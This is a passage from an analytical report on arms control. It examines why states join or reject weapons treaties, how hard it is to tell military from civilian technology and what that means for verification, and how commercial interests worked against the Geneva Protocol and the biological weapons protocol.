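The nuclear treaty fits the sceptics' claim best. Of the 197 states that could join, 75 have, but none of the nine that own nuclear weapons is among them. If ownership made no difference to a state's decision, the chance of that would be only about 1%. South Africa is a party, but it had dismantled its six bombs by 1991, before the treaty existed. Ownership cannot be the only reason states stay out, because more than a hundred states without nuclear weapons have also not joined, including American allies that rely on the US arsenal for protection.

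Cluster munitions give a different result. Campaigners who monitor the treaty have counted 34 countries that made these weapons. Half of them (17) joined it, compared with nearly 60% of all other countries. Having made the weapon is therefore a weak predictor of whether a state will ban it, though this comparison doesn't account for alliances, wealth or forms of government.

Expected use in a future war seems to matter more. Many producers that stayed out have a neighbour they prepare to fight, including India and Pakistan, the two Koreas, Israel, and Greece and Turkey. Belgium, Switzerland and the Netherlands had no such neighbour in 2008, and they joined. Brazil is an exception because it refused to join despite facing no comparable threat, but it also exported the weapons.

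Nuclear weapons do not seem to substitute for mines and cluster munitions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have stayed out of all three treaties. The other two, Britain and France, do not border a rival, and they joined the two conventional bans.

Britain's decision to give up cluster munitions also counts against the idea that governments only give up what their armed forces no longer want. British troops had used the weapons in Iraq in 2003, and the military hoped to keep two types. The prime minister, Gordon Brown, overruled it during the final negotiations in May 2008, and by 2013 Britain had destroyed more than 38 million bomblets. However, Britain did have guided bombs that could attack many of the same targets.

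### Missiles that both superpowers wanted

The hardest cases for the sceptics are the agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles that each was spending heavily on. In *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), Maurer examines one of these agreements and distinguishes three reasons for wanting a limit. People who want disarmament hope to reduce arsenals and weaken the groups that promote them. Those who want stability try to restrict weapons that make striking first tempting. Others want an advantage, either through terms that restrict a rival more or through a limit on weapons that the rival is better at making.

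Maurer's main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted interceptors designed to shoot down incoming missiles. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American superiority in electronics and computing would eventually produce a much better system than the Soviet one. In March 1969 Laird proposed building a dozen interceptor sites. Officials at the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to stop construction because they thought interceptors would upset the balance between the superpowers.

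That August the Senate split 50–50 on funding the first phase of two sites, and the vice president broke the tie. The close vote led Laird and Packard to conclude that they would not get the other ten sites soon. They began to favour a strict treaty because it would hold the Soviet Union to the level Congress was likely to allow the United States. In April 1970 American negotiators proposed one or two bases for each side, and the Soviet Union quickly accepted the principle of a low limit.

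A few months later, the Senate debate suggested that Congress might pay for more sites after all if they protected missile fields in the Midwest. In 1971 the Pentagon pressed for four American bases to one Soviet base. The American delegation eventually came down to two to one, but the Soviet side insisted on equality. The Pentagon then proposed that the United States protect its silos with thousands of short-range interceptors while the Soviet Union kept only its site near Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger decided that only equality was negotiable, and the final treaty allowed each side two bases, later cut to one.

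The Pentagon's changes of position suggest a better way to measure what a state would lose by signing a treaty. A government compares the weapons it would have under the treaty with those it would probably have without one, which may be far fewer than it wants. Laird valued interceptors as much in late 1969 as he had in March, but he no longer expected to get them.

The treaty also preserved some of what he wanted. It allowed research and some testing, and each party could withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, as the United States did in 2002. According to Maurer, the Pentagon insisted on keeping the right to test even though this made Soviet cheating harder to detect. The treaty gave supporters of stability an immediate limit and let supporters of advantage keep the option of building a better system later.

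The treaty on intermediate-range missiles went further, because each side destroyed modern weapons. The Soviet Union eliminated 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The Soviet SS-20 carried three warheads and had entered service only about ten years earlier. In exchange, the United States gave up the Pershing II, which could reach targets in the western Soviet Union within about ten minutes. Both sides had substitutes, since Soviet long-range missiles could still hit European cities and the treaty did not restrict American missiles on ships, submarines and aircraft.

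This is strong evidence against the claim that states limit only weapons they do not need. The two governments gave up missiles they valued to get rid of each other's. A total ban on nuclear weapons would have been a very different bargain. The superpowers together held more than 60,000 warheads in 1986. The United States and Russia now have about 10,000, including retired ones, and each can still destroy the other.

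### Why equal numbers helped

Cold War arms control also served political purposes. Cameron points out that American leaders wanted to limit competition with Moscow and also reassure allies who depended on American strength. Kennedy's defense secretary, Robert McNamara, defended the 1963 test ban by telling the Senate that it could increase American nuclear superiority, because the United States was better at the underground tests that the treaty allowed.

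Such arguments help a government win support at home but do little to persuade a rival. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) recounts that American policy in the 1940s and 1950s aimed to lock in a lead in nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union was unlikely to accept a freeze that kept it permanently behind. Much of the American lead had disappeared before the two sides agreed on limits. By then an extra missile was also worth less, because each side could retaliate after an attack.

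Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker has to aim two warheads at a silo to be confident of destroying it. If each missile carries a single warhead, an attacker would need 2,000 missiles to destroy the other side's 1,000, so neither side can disarm the other, even with a hundred more missiles. But if each missile carries three warheads, 667 missiles could attack all 1,000 silos and leave 333 in reserve. Equal numbers of launchers would no longer make either side safe from a first strike.

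One weakness of the superpowers' 1972 agreement on offensive missiles was that it limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile. Cameron says it froze the two sides at approximate parity, although the Soviet Union could have about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States only 1,054. The United States had about twice as many warheads, partly because it had begun putting several on each missile. Each government could tell its critics that it was ahead in something important. Schelling complained in 1985 that the negotiators had argued over numbers while the superpowers raced to improve accuracy and speed.

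Parity therefore helped, because it made an advantage harder to win by building more launchers and gave negotiators a number that neither government would have to defend as a surrender. Rivals have sometimes accepted unequal terms, as Japan did in 1922, but after the 1972 agreement Congress asked that future treaties not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. Much of what is known about the US-Soviet negotiations comes from American archives, and Maurer warns that the evidence on Soviet motives is limited.

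### Leaving the mine ban

A state's stake in a weapon can grow after it joins a ban. Finland hesitated to join the mine ban because it has a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and planned to use mines to slow an invasion. It joined in 2012 and destroyed about a million mines. Poland ratified the treaty the same year and also destroyed its stock.

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led Poland, Finland and the Baltic states to reconsider the Ottawa treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines. Russian minefields did much to stop Ukraine's counteroffensive in 2023. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania recommended leaving the treaty, citing the increased threat from Russia and Belarus. The Baltic states left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. Lithuania had already left the cluster-munitions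 convention in March 2025, although it held no such weapons.

These governments had given up mines when they thought a land war was unlikely. The treaty let them leave on six months' notice, but a state that is at war when the six months end must stay until the fighting stops. Ukraine therefore could not leave while its war continued. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, which the text does not provide for.

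Norway also borders Russia, but it stayed in the mine-ban treaty. It had hosted the final negotiations in 1997, and its border is short and lies in the sparsely populated far north. It may have stayed because it was attached to the treaty or because it had less military need for mines. Most other parties have also stayed, but few face a threat like Finland's.

### The expiry of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Its expiry in February 2026 is weaker evidence of a change in stakes than the mine-ban withdrawals, because neither government had to decide to leave. The treaty allowed only one extension of up to five years, which they used in 2021, so keeping legally binding limits would have required a new agreement. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the limits. In September 2025 President Putin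 offered to observe them for another year if the United States did the same, but the two governments reached no agreement before the treaty expired.

Still, American officials had come to see a limit shared only with Russia as less useful. Fujimoto and Benz note that in a 2022 policy review, the United States expected to face two major nuclear powers, Russia and China, by 2030. The Pentagon has estimated that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by then.

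Parity is harder to arrange among three countries than between two. To match 1,550 Russian and 1,000 Chinese warheads combined, the United States would need 2,550. Russia would then have about 60% of the American total and might demand more. Two countries cannot each have as many warheads as both their rivals combined unless the third has none. A government that only wants to be sure it can retaliate has less of a problem, because it can rely on submarines that would survive an attack instead of matching every warhead. The difficulty remains for governments that still count warheads, as the Senate has often done.

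### Autonomous weapons

The value of autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control, lies mostly in the future. Talks on them take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In October 2026, 163 states backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations on rules. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that only the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it.

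The convention's review conference met in Geneva the following month. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). None of the seven is a leading developer of these weapons. The conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. An expert group will recommend whether the instrument should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

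Magnus Løvold of Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, followed the drafting closely. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol became weaker through the last night. At about two in the morning, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and an hour and a half later they were gone. The result went only slightly further than the previous mandate, which was to "consider and formulate" elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025).

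Løvold blames both Russia and the United States. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a report in The Guardian, thought Russia had deliberately obstructed the talks, while the American delegates had looked for a compromise. Under the consensus rule, Russia's opposition alone would have been enough to block an agreement. The outcome is therefore weaker evidence of what most military powers would accept than the October vote is.

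Whether a country makes such weapons does not reliably predict its position. Antena 3 reports that China, Iran and Ukraine were open to a protocol, while South Korea, Japan and Turkey preferred a non-binding agreement. Ukraine's position is surprising because the country depends heavily on drones in its war with Russia. China's is easier to reconcile with its military interests. It has proposed banning only "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, defined so narrowly that the ban would not cover a system that a human could switch off after launch.

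States agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995 under the same consensus rule that governs the talks on autonomous weapons, but officers expected little from those lasers. Autonomous weapons would be hard to replace with existing ones, since a drone that finds its own target can keep working after an enemy has jammed its radio link. The leading military powers are racing to build them, and the consensus process has produced two more years of talks instead of a ban.

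Løvold urges governments that want binding rules to negotiate somewhere else, as others did with mines and cluster munitions. They could probably agree on a text sooner that way, but Russia and the United States would be free to ignore it.

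## How does civilian use of a technology change what can be agreed?

A drone that attacks tanks may use the same motors, camera and batteries as one that inspects crops. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note that almost all technology has both military and civilian uses, and that every modern arms-control agreement limits something with a civilian counterpart. Civilian use alone therefore cannot explain why some negotiations fail.

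A yes-or-no "dual-use" label also puts armoured vehicles in the same class as uranium enrichment. An armoured van for carrying banknotes is easy to tell from a tank, but an enrichment plant looks much the same whether its uranium is for a power station or a bomb. Vaynman and Volpe replace the label with two measures. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use of a technology, and integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it.

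### Telling military from civilian use

Distinguishability has four attributes.

| Attribute | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical characteristics** | Warships have heavy armour and large guns. | Microscopic organisms can have both medical and military uses. |
| **Development pathway** | Yards build warships to special designs and mass-produce merchant ships. | One enrichment plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. |
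| **Deployment pattern** | In the 1970s missiles stood in remote silos, while civilian space rockets stood on open launch pads. | Military and civilian satellites follow similar orbits. |
| **Speed of conversion** | Turning a merchant ship into a battleship would take major rebuilding. | A spacecraft built for docking could quickly become a weapon against satellites. |

A technology may score high on one of the four attributes and low on another, so Vaynman and Volpe weigh all four and give an overall score of high or low. When the score is low, a state needs more information to check that its rival is keeping to a limit, because the rival could cheat inside a legitimate factory. The score does not measure how much harm the extra monitoring would do.

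### What else inspectors would see

Integration, which determines that harm, has two attributes: the range of tasks a technology performs and its marginal cost, the cost of making and using one more unit. Vaynman and Volpe take both from economic research on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the computer, which spread into more uses as they become cheaper.

They score military and civilian integration separately because the two can differ. Armies use artillery in many kinds of operation, but its main civilian use is to set off avalanches safely. Only a few specialised military units handle chemical weapons, while the chemical industry supplies much of the economy.

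Inspecting a technology with many military uses can expose other weapons that rely on it. For example, an inspector who examines one type of drone may find weaknesses that other drones share. The inspector may also see unrelated forces housed at the same site. Even a visit to a civilian drone factory could show a rival how many military drones the country could build in a war, and which buildings to bomb to prevent it. Wide civilian use adds the risk that inspectors will pass trade secrets to competing firms in their own country. Vaynman and Volpe assume that governments care most about protecting their armed forces, and almost as much about protecting their economic power.

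Both measures fit into Coe and Vaynman's model of the transparency–security trade-off. Low distinguishability reduces τ, the share of attempts to arm that a state detects with its own satellites and spies. High integration increases W_A, what the inspecting state could expect from a conflict after learning its rival's secrets. In the earlier worked example, inspecting a technology with few uses might raise W_A to 7.2, which still allowed a deal, but inspecting one with many uses might raise it to 7.8, which ruled a deal out.

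### Four predictions

Combining the two measures gives four cells, each with its own prediction.

| | **Easy to tell military from civilian use** | **Hard to tell military from civilian use** |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses (low integration)** | Best prospects. States need little extra monitoring, and inspections would reveal little else. | Modest prospects. States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them, and they limit a narrow range of activities. |
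| **Many uses (high integration)** | Modest prospects. Inspections would reveal too much, so states rely on their own intelligence or restrict what inspectors can visit. | Worst prospects. States need intrusive inspections and cannot safely accept them. |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last cell, for technologies that are widely used and hard to tell apart, the "dead zone".

### Twenty-nine episodes

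To test these predictions, Vaynman and Volpe tried to list every technology that modern states have used as a weapon or as a platform for one, such as a ship or a rocket. They checked the list against the full text of every arms-control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and searched histories of failed negotiations for technologies that no agreement covered. The list has 24 technologies. Five of them (biotechnology, drones, firearms, rockets and space technology) changed enough to appear twice, which makes 29 episodes.

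The study scored each episode against the criteria in a codebook. It then used treaty terms, negotiating records and governments' internal discussions to see whether states had encountered the problem the theory predicted, and graded how well each episode supported the theory. The table totals the outcomes and grades.

| Cell | Episodes | Episodes with an agreement | Strong support for the theory |
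|---|---|---|---|
| Few uses, easy to tell apart | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Few uses, hard to tell apart | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| Many uses, easy to tell apart | 16 | 16 | 13 |
| Many uses, hard to tell apart | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| **Total** | **29** | **22** | **23** |

Of the other six episodes, the authors graded one as moderate support, five as neutral and none as evidence against the theory.

The cell with the best prospects for agreement contains only space technology from 1957 to 1970 and long-range rockets since 1970. The superpowers reached agreements on both.

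Some technologies had few uses, but their military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart. In this group, states reached agreements on chemical weapons, biological weapons before 1953 and nuclear technology, for which they accepted international inspections of civilian plants. They did not agree on rockets before 1970, firearms before 1840 or hypersonic vehicles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. Vaynman and Volpe treat the firearms and hypersonic cases as neutral because states had other reasons not to want a limit.

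The largest cell covers most conventional weapons:

- at sea, naval vessels, submarines and torpedoes;
- in the air, aeroplanes, helicopters, airships, air defences, cruise missiles and drones before 2006;
- on land, armoured vehicles, artillery, machine guns, firearms since 1840, explosives, lasers and railcars.

The limits on airships, railcars and torpedoes are neutral cases because victors imposed them on defeated countries. In the other cases, states protected their secrets in one of the two ways the theory predicts. Some agreements, like the interwar naval treaties, had no inspections, while others limited inspections to particular places or times. The Korean armistice of 1953 let inspectors count weapons only at named ports of entry, and the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel let them do so only in certain zones. The INF Treaty's inspections ended after 13 years, which left each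 side to rely on its own intelligence.

The dead zone contains cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Drones entered it when commercial competition lowered the price of small drones, and armies and companies found many new uses for them. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention. Vaynman and Volpe count it as moderate support for their theory because states could agree on a ban but not on how to verify it.

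### From the missile freeze to SALT I

Rockets and space technology are the most useful test of the theory because each moved from one cell to another while the main rivals stayed the same.

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the superpowers explore freezing "the numbers and kinds" of their offensive and defensive strategic nuclear vehicles (bombers and missiles). American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch sites. But according to a 1962 estimate, the Soviet space and military programmes used "the same boosters and launching facilities", so a rocket on a pad might carry either a satellite or a warhead. The United States therefore asked to inspect both missile and space facilities. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

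American officials had not settled the details among themselves either. The State Department's *Summary of Actions*, a record of a June 1964 meeting, lists four unresolved issues: how to control launchers, how far to limit research and testing, which anti-missile systems to include, and whether spot inspections also required aerial surveillance.

By the early 1970s, space launchers and long-range missiles looked different. Space launchers had grown larger to lift heavier loads, and they still used liquid fuel and stood at well-known sites with extensive support buildings. The Soviet Union had meanwhile moved its long-range missiles into hardened silos. A 1971 American estimate distinguished the two programmes with little difficulty. In the SALT I talks, the United States stopped demanding inspections, and in 1972 the two sides agreed to limit missile launchers.

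Coe and Vaynman had attributed the same change to better satellites. In their account, these could reliably observe silos and submarines but not the missiles themselves, so negotiators limited launchers. Vaynman and Volpe agree that satellites helped, but they argue that the rockets had also become easier to tell apart, regardless of picture quality. They cite the 1971 estimate, which attributed the analysts' success to differences in Soviet boosters and launch sites.

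The two explanations are hard to separate. A silo is distinguishable because it has no civilian use, and it is easy for a satellite to count because it doesn't move. Sharper satellite images can also reveal existing differences. The 1971 estimate is good evidence that analysts could tell the rockets apart, but it does not prove that this was why the United States dropped its demand for inspections.

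The limits also covered different things. A freeze on missiles would have required checks on factories as well as launch sites. Another State Department record, a Johnson-era list of possible arms-control measures, states that American surveillance "may be satisfactory" for checking reductions in strategic weapons. It does not say the same about a freeze on producing missiles and bombers, since much of that work happens indoors.

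Finally, the Soviet Union was far behind in long-range missiles in 1964, and a freeze would have kept it there. By 1972 it had caught up in launchers. Distinguishability, satellites, the scope of the limit and the balance of forces all changed in those eight years, so these two cases cannot show which mattered most.

### The talks on anti-satellite weapons

In the 1960s, American intelligence was fairly confident that it could tell scientific satellites from those carrying nuclear weapons. A 1966 report concluded that the Soviet Union would find it extremely difficult to conceal a programme to put bombs in orbit. The United States could therefore accept the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit, without provisions for inspecting satellites.

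During the 1970s the superpowers developed space stations and the Space Shuttle, which had to meet and dock with other spacecraft in orbit. A craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Soviet officials even feared that the Shuttle might drop a nuclear weapon on Moscow. Armed forces also came to depend on satellites for navigation, surveillance and finding targets, while companies began selling satellite services to shipping firms and surveyors.

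In 1978 President Carter's administration began talks with the Soviet Union on banning anti-satellite weapons. Senior officials had recognised the previous August that verification "would be extremely difficult", because so many systems built for other purposes could also attack satellites. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans refused because they considered it a civilian vehicle, but they found no way to prove that it would never attack a satellite. They also worried about weapons hidden on Soviet satellites.

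The anti-satellite talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the thaw in relations. In June 1979, the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited long-range missiles and bombers. This contrast is probably the best evidence for Vaynman and Volpe's argument, because poor relations cannot easily explain why the two countries agreed on missiles but not on satellites. The evidence is imperfect, though, because they had been negotiating SALT II for almost seven years and an anti-satellite ban for only one.

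Vaynman and Volpe count two further failures, in 1981–82 and 1987–89. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify because some systems built for other missions could attack satellites. It said inspections might help, but the information they disclosed could create "an unacceptable risk". During the same decade the superpowers worked out highly intrusive inspections for the INF Treaty.

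The Reagan administration's objections are weaker evidence than the Carter administration's. Reagan's administration was developing an anti-satellite missile, partly to threaten Soviet satellites that tracked American ships, and its plans for missile defence relied on similar technology. Officials who wanted to keep these programmes had a reason to emphasise the difficulty of verification in a public report, even if the difficulty was real. Vaynman and Volpe refer readers to the historian Aaron Bateman for a contrary view. Carter, however, wanted a ban, and his officials raised the difficulty in private.

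For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states limit what they do instead of what they possess. In April 2022, for example, the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles. Other countries can detect such a test from the debris, without inspecting satellites. But they learn of a violation only after it has caused damage.

### How strong is the evidence?

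The data support the claim about distinguishability better than the claim about integration. All 18 episodes in which observers could easily tell military from civilian use produced some agreement, though victors imposed the limits in three of them. Only 4 of the other 11 episodes produced any agreement.

To see the effect of integration, we can compare episodes within those 11. States reached an agreement in three of the six episodes with few uses and in one of the five with many. If integration made no difference, a gap at least this large in the predicted direction would still occur by chance about 35% of the time. Vaynman and Volpe could reply that they also predict what agreements will look like, and that the negotiating records show governments worrying about what inspectors would see. That is reasonable, but it makes the theory depend more on how they interpret those records than on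 the number of cases.

Some of their scores are open to question. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical weapons and post-1953 biotechnology the same scores (low distinguishability, low military integration and high civilian integration) but place only biotechnology in the dead zone. They explain this by saying that chemical weapons have a narrow military role, but they describe biological weapons in the same way. Moving chemical weapons into the dead zone would make the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has intrusive inspections, a clear counterexample. Moving biotechnology out of it would also be a problem, because the theory would then predict inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention, which has none.

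The grading also favours the theory in places. It counts the lack of any agreement on motor vehicles as strong support, but the lack of one on hypersonic vehicles as neutral. The paper's summary of results records attempts to limit cyber weapons, drones and space technology, but none to limit motor vehicles. States may simply have had little interest in limiting them. Coe and Vaynman note that the interwar powers could have avoided having to tell military vehicles from civilian ones by banning both, but the cost to their economies might have been too high.

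An agreement also counts even if it restricts very little. Lasers are among the successes, although the 1995 protocol covers only blinding weapons.

Hindsight may have influenced the results as well. The authors knew how each negotiation had ended when they scored the technology and set the boundaries between periods. The codebook reduces this risk but does not remove it. A fairer test would have people who did not know the outcomes assign the scores from the technical descriptions.

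Vaynman and Volpe examine the effect of technology with all else equal, and do not claim that it decides the outcome. They suggest that politics and the balance of power may matter most when the technology creates few obstacles. For example, if China caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, the two countries could limit them without worrying much about civilian rockets. If China caught up in cyber weapons, verifying limits on them would still be a problem.

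According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, when people disagree about what arms control is for, the agreements that succeed serve several purposes at once. A limit that is easy to verify may still fail because too few people in each government want it. For example, New START covered long-range missiles, which are in the category most favourable to agreement, but the United States and Russia did not replace it.

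### Why the data leave out microprocessors

Vaynman and Volpe exclude any technology that cannot be a weapon or a weapon platform on its own. This rules out components, such as a microprocessor or a rocket's fuel pump. It also rules out technologies that improve weapons, such as stealth, and those that only support armed forces, such as communications. They also exclude methods of industrial production.

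They excluded these technologies to avoid making their theory look better than it is. Most of the excluded technologies are widely used, with military and civilian uses that are hard to tell apart, and by their account no international agreement limits them. Adding 20 of them would change the dead zone's record from one agreement in 5 episodes to one in 25. But states have little to gain from jointly limiting something like electricity, so the absence of a treaty does not show that verification problems prevented one.

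The rule makes the test fairer but leaves out components that states might have good reason to limit. The data therefore cannot show directly how a limit on AI chips would fare, although Vaynman and Volpe expect military AI itself to fall in the dead zone.

Their treatment of nuclear technology also fits the rule poorly. They score the capacity to produce fissile material. This material is a component of a bomb, and the plants that make it are a means of production. States have agreed to inspections of those plants, so a treaty can cover a component at least sometimes. But fissile material has few uses outside reactors and bombs, while microprocessors are used in products ranging from missiles to washing machines.

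## How does profit work against a limit?

Civilian use can make a limit hard to check, and it usually means somebody earns money from the technology. These are separate problems. For example, inspectors could easily confirm that a country had closed its passenger airports, but no government would agree to close them.

Commercial advantage can work against a limit in three ways. A state that complies gives up income. For a state that cheats, the banned activity may pay for itself, whereas a secret missile programme only costs money. And inspectors may learn trade secrets from firms that are complying with the limit.

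### Adding income to the worked example

In Coe and Vaynman's model, trying to arm always costs a state money. A small change to the earlier worked example shows what happens if the attempt also earns money. The change is this report's own, and the numbers are invented.

In the original example, a deal that avoided an arms race created a surplus of 1 for states A and B to share. To deter B from cheating, A had to detect at least 36% of B's attempts to arm. If the banned activity also earns B an income r each period, B gives up that income under the deal and gets it back if the deal ends.

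With a discount factor of 0.9, an income of r per period for ever is worth 10r. B can therefore expect 2 + 10r without a deal, instead of 2, and the surplus S falls to 1 − 10r. The net cost of an attempt to arm falls from 0.1 to 0.1 − r, because B earns r while it cheats. B's gain from becoming armed stays at 3, since it has the income either way. The condition for a deal becomes

0.9(0.2 + 0.8τ)(1 − 10r) ≥ 0.44 + r,

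where τ is still the share of attempts that A detects.

| Income per period (r) | Surplus (S) | Minimum τ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.86 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | No level is enough |

The deal becomes impossible once r exceeds 0.046. At that point the two states together would still be 0.54 better off with the deal than with an arms race, but A could not offer B enough to make compliance worthwhile, even if A detected every attempt to cheat.

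Profit raises the minimum τ mainly because B loses income by complying. At r = 0.02, the resulting smaller surplus alone would raise the minimum from 0.36 to 0.51, while the lower cost of cheating alone would raise it only to 0.39. The lost income matters more because B gives it up in every future period, whereas each attempt to cheat brings in only one period's income. B may not earn even that much, because a business with customers is harder to hide than a laboratory. If A also earned money from the banned activity, the surplus would shrink further.

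The result depends on B keeping its income after the deal collapses. If A were B's main customer and would stop buying after a collapse, B would have a commercial reason to comply.

Exposing trade secrets also reduces the surplus. Suppose inspections cost B's firms 0.02 each period and nobody in A benefits. S again falls to 0.8 and the minimum τ rises to 0.51. If A's firms gained what B's firms lost, S would stay at 1 and A could in principle compensate B. But A's government would have to pay for secrets its firms had acquired, and B might worry that stronger industry would help A in a war.

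### Letting the income continue

Negotiators can try to avoid the loss of income with a carve-out, an exemption that lets B keep earning it while the deal bans only the military activity. B then has the income with or without the deal, so S returns to 1 and the minimum τ to 0.36, however large r is.

The disadvantage of a carve-out is that lawful activity can hide cheating. Under a complete ban, any plant still running is a violation, but with a carve-out, A has to find out what each plant is doing. Suppose A would detect 60% of attempts under a complete ban but only 30% with a carve-out. At r = 0.02, the complete ban would work because it requires a detection rate of 55%, and the carve-out would fail because it requires 36%. At r = 0.05, neither would work. But if A could still detect 40% of attempts with the carve-out, the carve-out would work at either income.

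The example shows how profit could prevent a deal, but not how often it does. Firms that oppose a limit often have allies in the armed forces, so the government might have refused anyway. To help judge this, we can look at what happened after the commercial objection went away and how other governments with similar industries behaved.

### The Senate and the Geneva Protocol

In 1922 the Senate approved, with no votes against, the Washington treaty banning the use of gas, which France later blocked. Four years later the Senate did not vote on the Geneva Protocol, which contained much the same ban.

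In between, the Foreign Relations Committee reported in favour of the protocol, but NTI says strong lobbying by the Army's Chemical Warfare Service and the chemical industry kept it from a vote. *U.S. Ratification Failure* names the head of the service, General Amos Fries, as the leader of a campaign that also included veterans' groups and the American Chemical Society. In August 1925, more than a thousand chemists at the society's meeting in Los Angeles passed resolutions condemning the ban as a danger to the country. President Coolidge's administration expected easy approval and did little to build support.

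The campaigners argued that gas was more humane than other weapons. According to EBSCO's account, they often claimed that 25% of soldiers hit by artillery shells died, compared with 3% of gas casualties. The usual estimates for all armies are about 90,000 deaths among roughly 1.3 million gas casualties, or about 7%, which is still much lower than the 25% claimed for artillery. They also argued that a ban would not work and that a stock of gas was the best deterrent, according to *Geneva Protocol on Chemical Warfare*.

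The chemical industry had little income to lose from the ban. The protocol restricted only the use of gas, so companies could keep making it along with dyes and fertilisers. The American military acquired no toxic agents between 1922 and 1937, so companies had few gas orders to protect.

The industry may have had a less direct commercial motive. Before the First World War, the United States bought most of its dyes from Germany. In *A Tariff to Dye For*, Steen describes how Congress set particularly high tariffs in 1922 to protect the American firms that had replaced the German suppliers. One argument for protecting them was that dye works could produce gas in a war, and outlawing gas would have weakened that argument. This might explain why companies cared about a treaty that didn't restrict their factories, but it is an inference. The Chemical Warfare Service had a clearer motive, since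 a ban threatened its reason for existing.

After the Second World War, military objections kept the United States out of the protocol. President Truman withdrew it from the Senate along with other inactive treaties. In 1952, when the Soviet Union called on all countries to ratify the protocol, the United States would not renounce the use of any weapon of mass destruction unless a disarmament agreement with effective safeguards eliminated that weapon.

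President Nixon sent the protocol back to the Senate in August 1970, and the American Chemical Society dropped its opposition the following month. Ratification still took more than four years. According to a State Department history, Nixon maintained that the protocol did not cover tear gas and herbicides, which American forces had used in Vietnam, and the Foreign Relations Committee would not accept that interpretation. On 10 December 1974 President Ford's administration offered to renounce the first use of both in war, with some exceptions. The committee approved the protocol unanimously on 12 December, and the full Senate did the same on 16 December. Ford ratified it in January 1975.

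Commercial lobbying therefore reinforced a military objection in 1926, but it cannot explain most of the 49-year delay that followed. Nobody knows whether Fries would have won without the companies, or whether the treaty's supporters would have beaten both if they had prepared better. The American delegation that negotiated the Washington naval treaty had included a senator, which NTI suggests may have helped that treaty in the Senate.

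### Inspectors in drug and biotechnology plants

The 1972 convention banning biological weapons did not provide for inspections. In 1995 its parties began negotiating a protocol to make compliance easier to check, and by 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed passages into a 218-page compromise. Under it, states would declare some of their biological facilities, and inspectors would regularly visit a selection of them. Over 50 of the roughly 55 states in the talks supported using his text as the basis for a final decision, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*.

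On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator Donald Mahley rejected the text and said no changes could make it acceptable. Rissanen (2001), in *United States Rejects Protocol*, called this a double rejection because the United States also refused to continue the negotiations. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, write that few governments had expected it to go that far.

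Part of Mahley's objection was that visits would expose trade secrets. Washington File's *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) gives examples. A plant's total capacity can reveal how large a market the company expects, and the arrangement of its equipment can reveal how it keeps costs down. The draft let companies conceal such details, but a company that did so might look guilty. A competitor could then falsely accuse it, and the company could disprove the accusation only by giving its secrets away. American drug companies, through their trade association, had opposed routine visits for years.

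Mahley also argued that the visits would catch hardly anyone. Inspectors can check a chemical weapons ban partly because only a limited number of plants make the most important ingredients, which are toxic and corrosive enough to require recognisable equipment. An undeclared plant of this kind is suspicious in itself. By contrast, almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work. Mahley put the number of relevant sites in the United States in the thousands or tens of thousands. If a country had 10,000 sites, declared 200 and received visits to 20 of those in a year, a secret programme at a randomly chosen site would have a 0.2% chance of being visited that year. A government that wanted to cheat could reduce the risk further by using an undeclared site.

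In the terms of the worked example, the visits would have exposed secrets while hardly raising τ. A government that expects nothing in return will find even a small commercial loss hard to justify.

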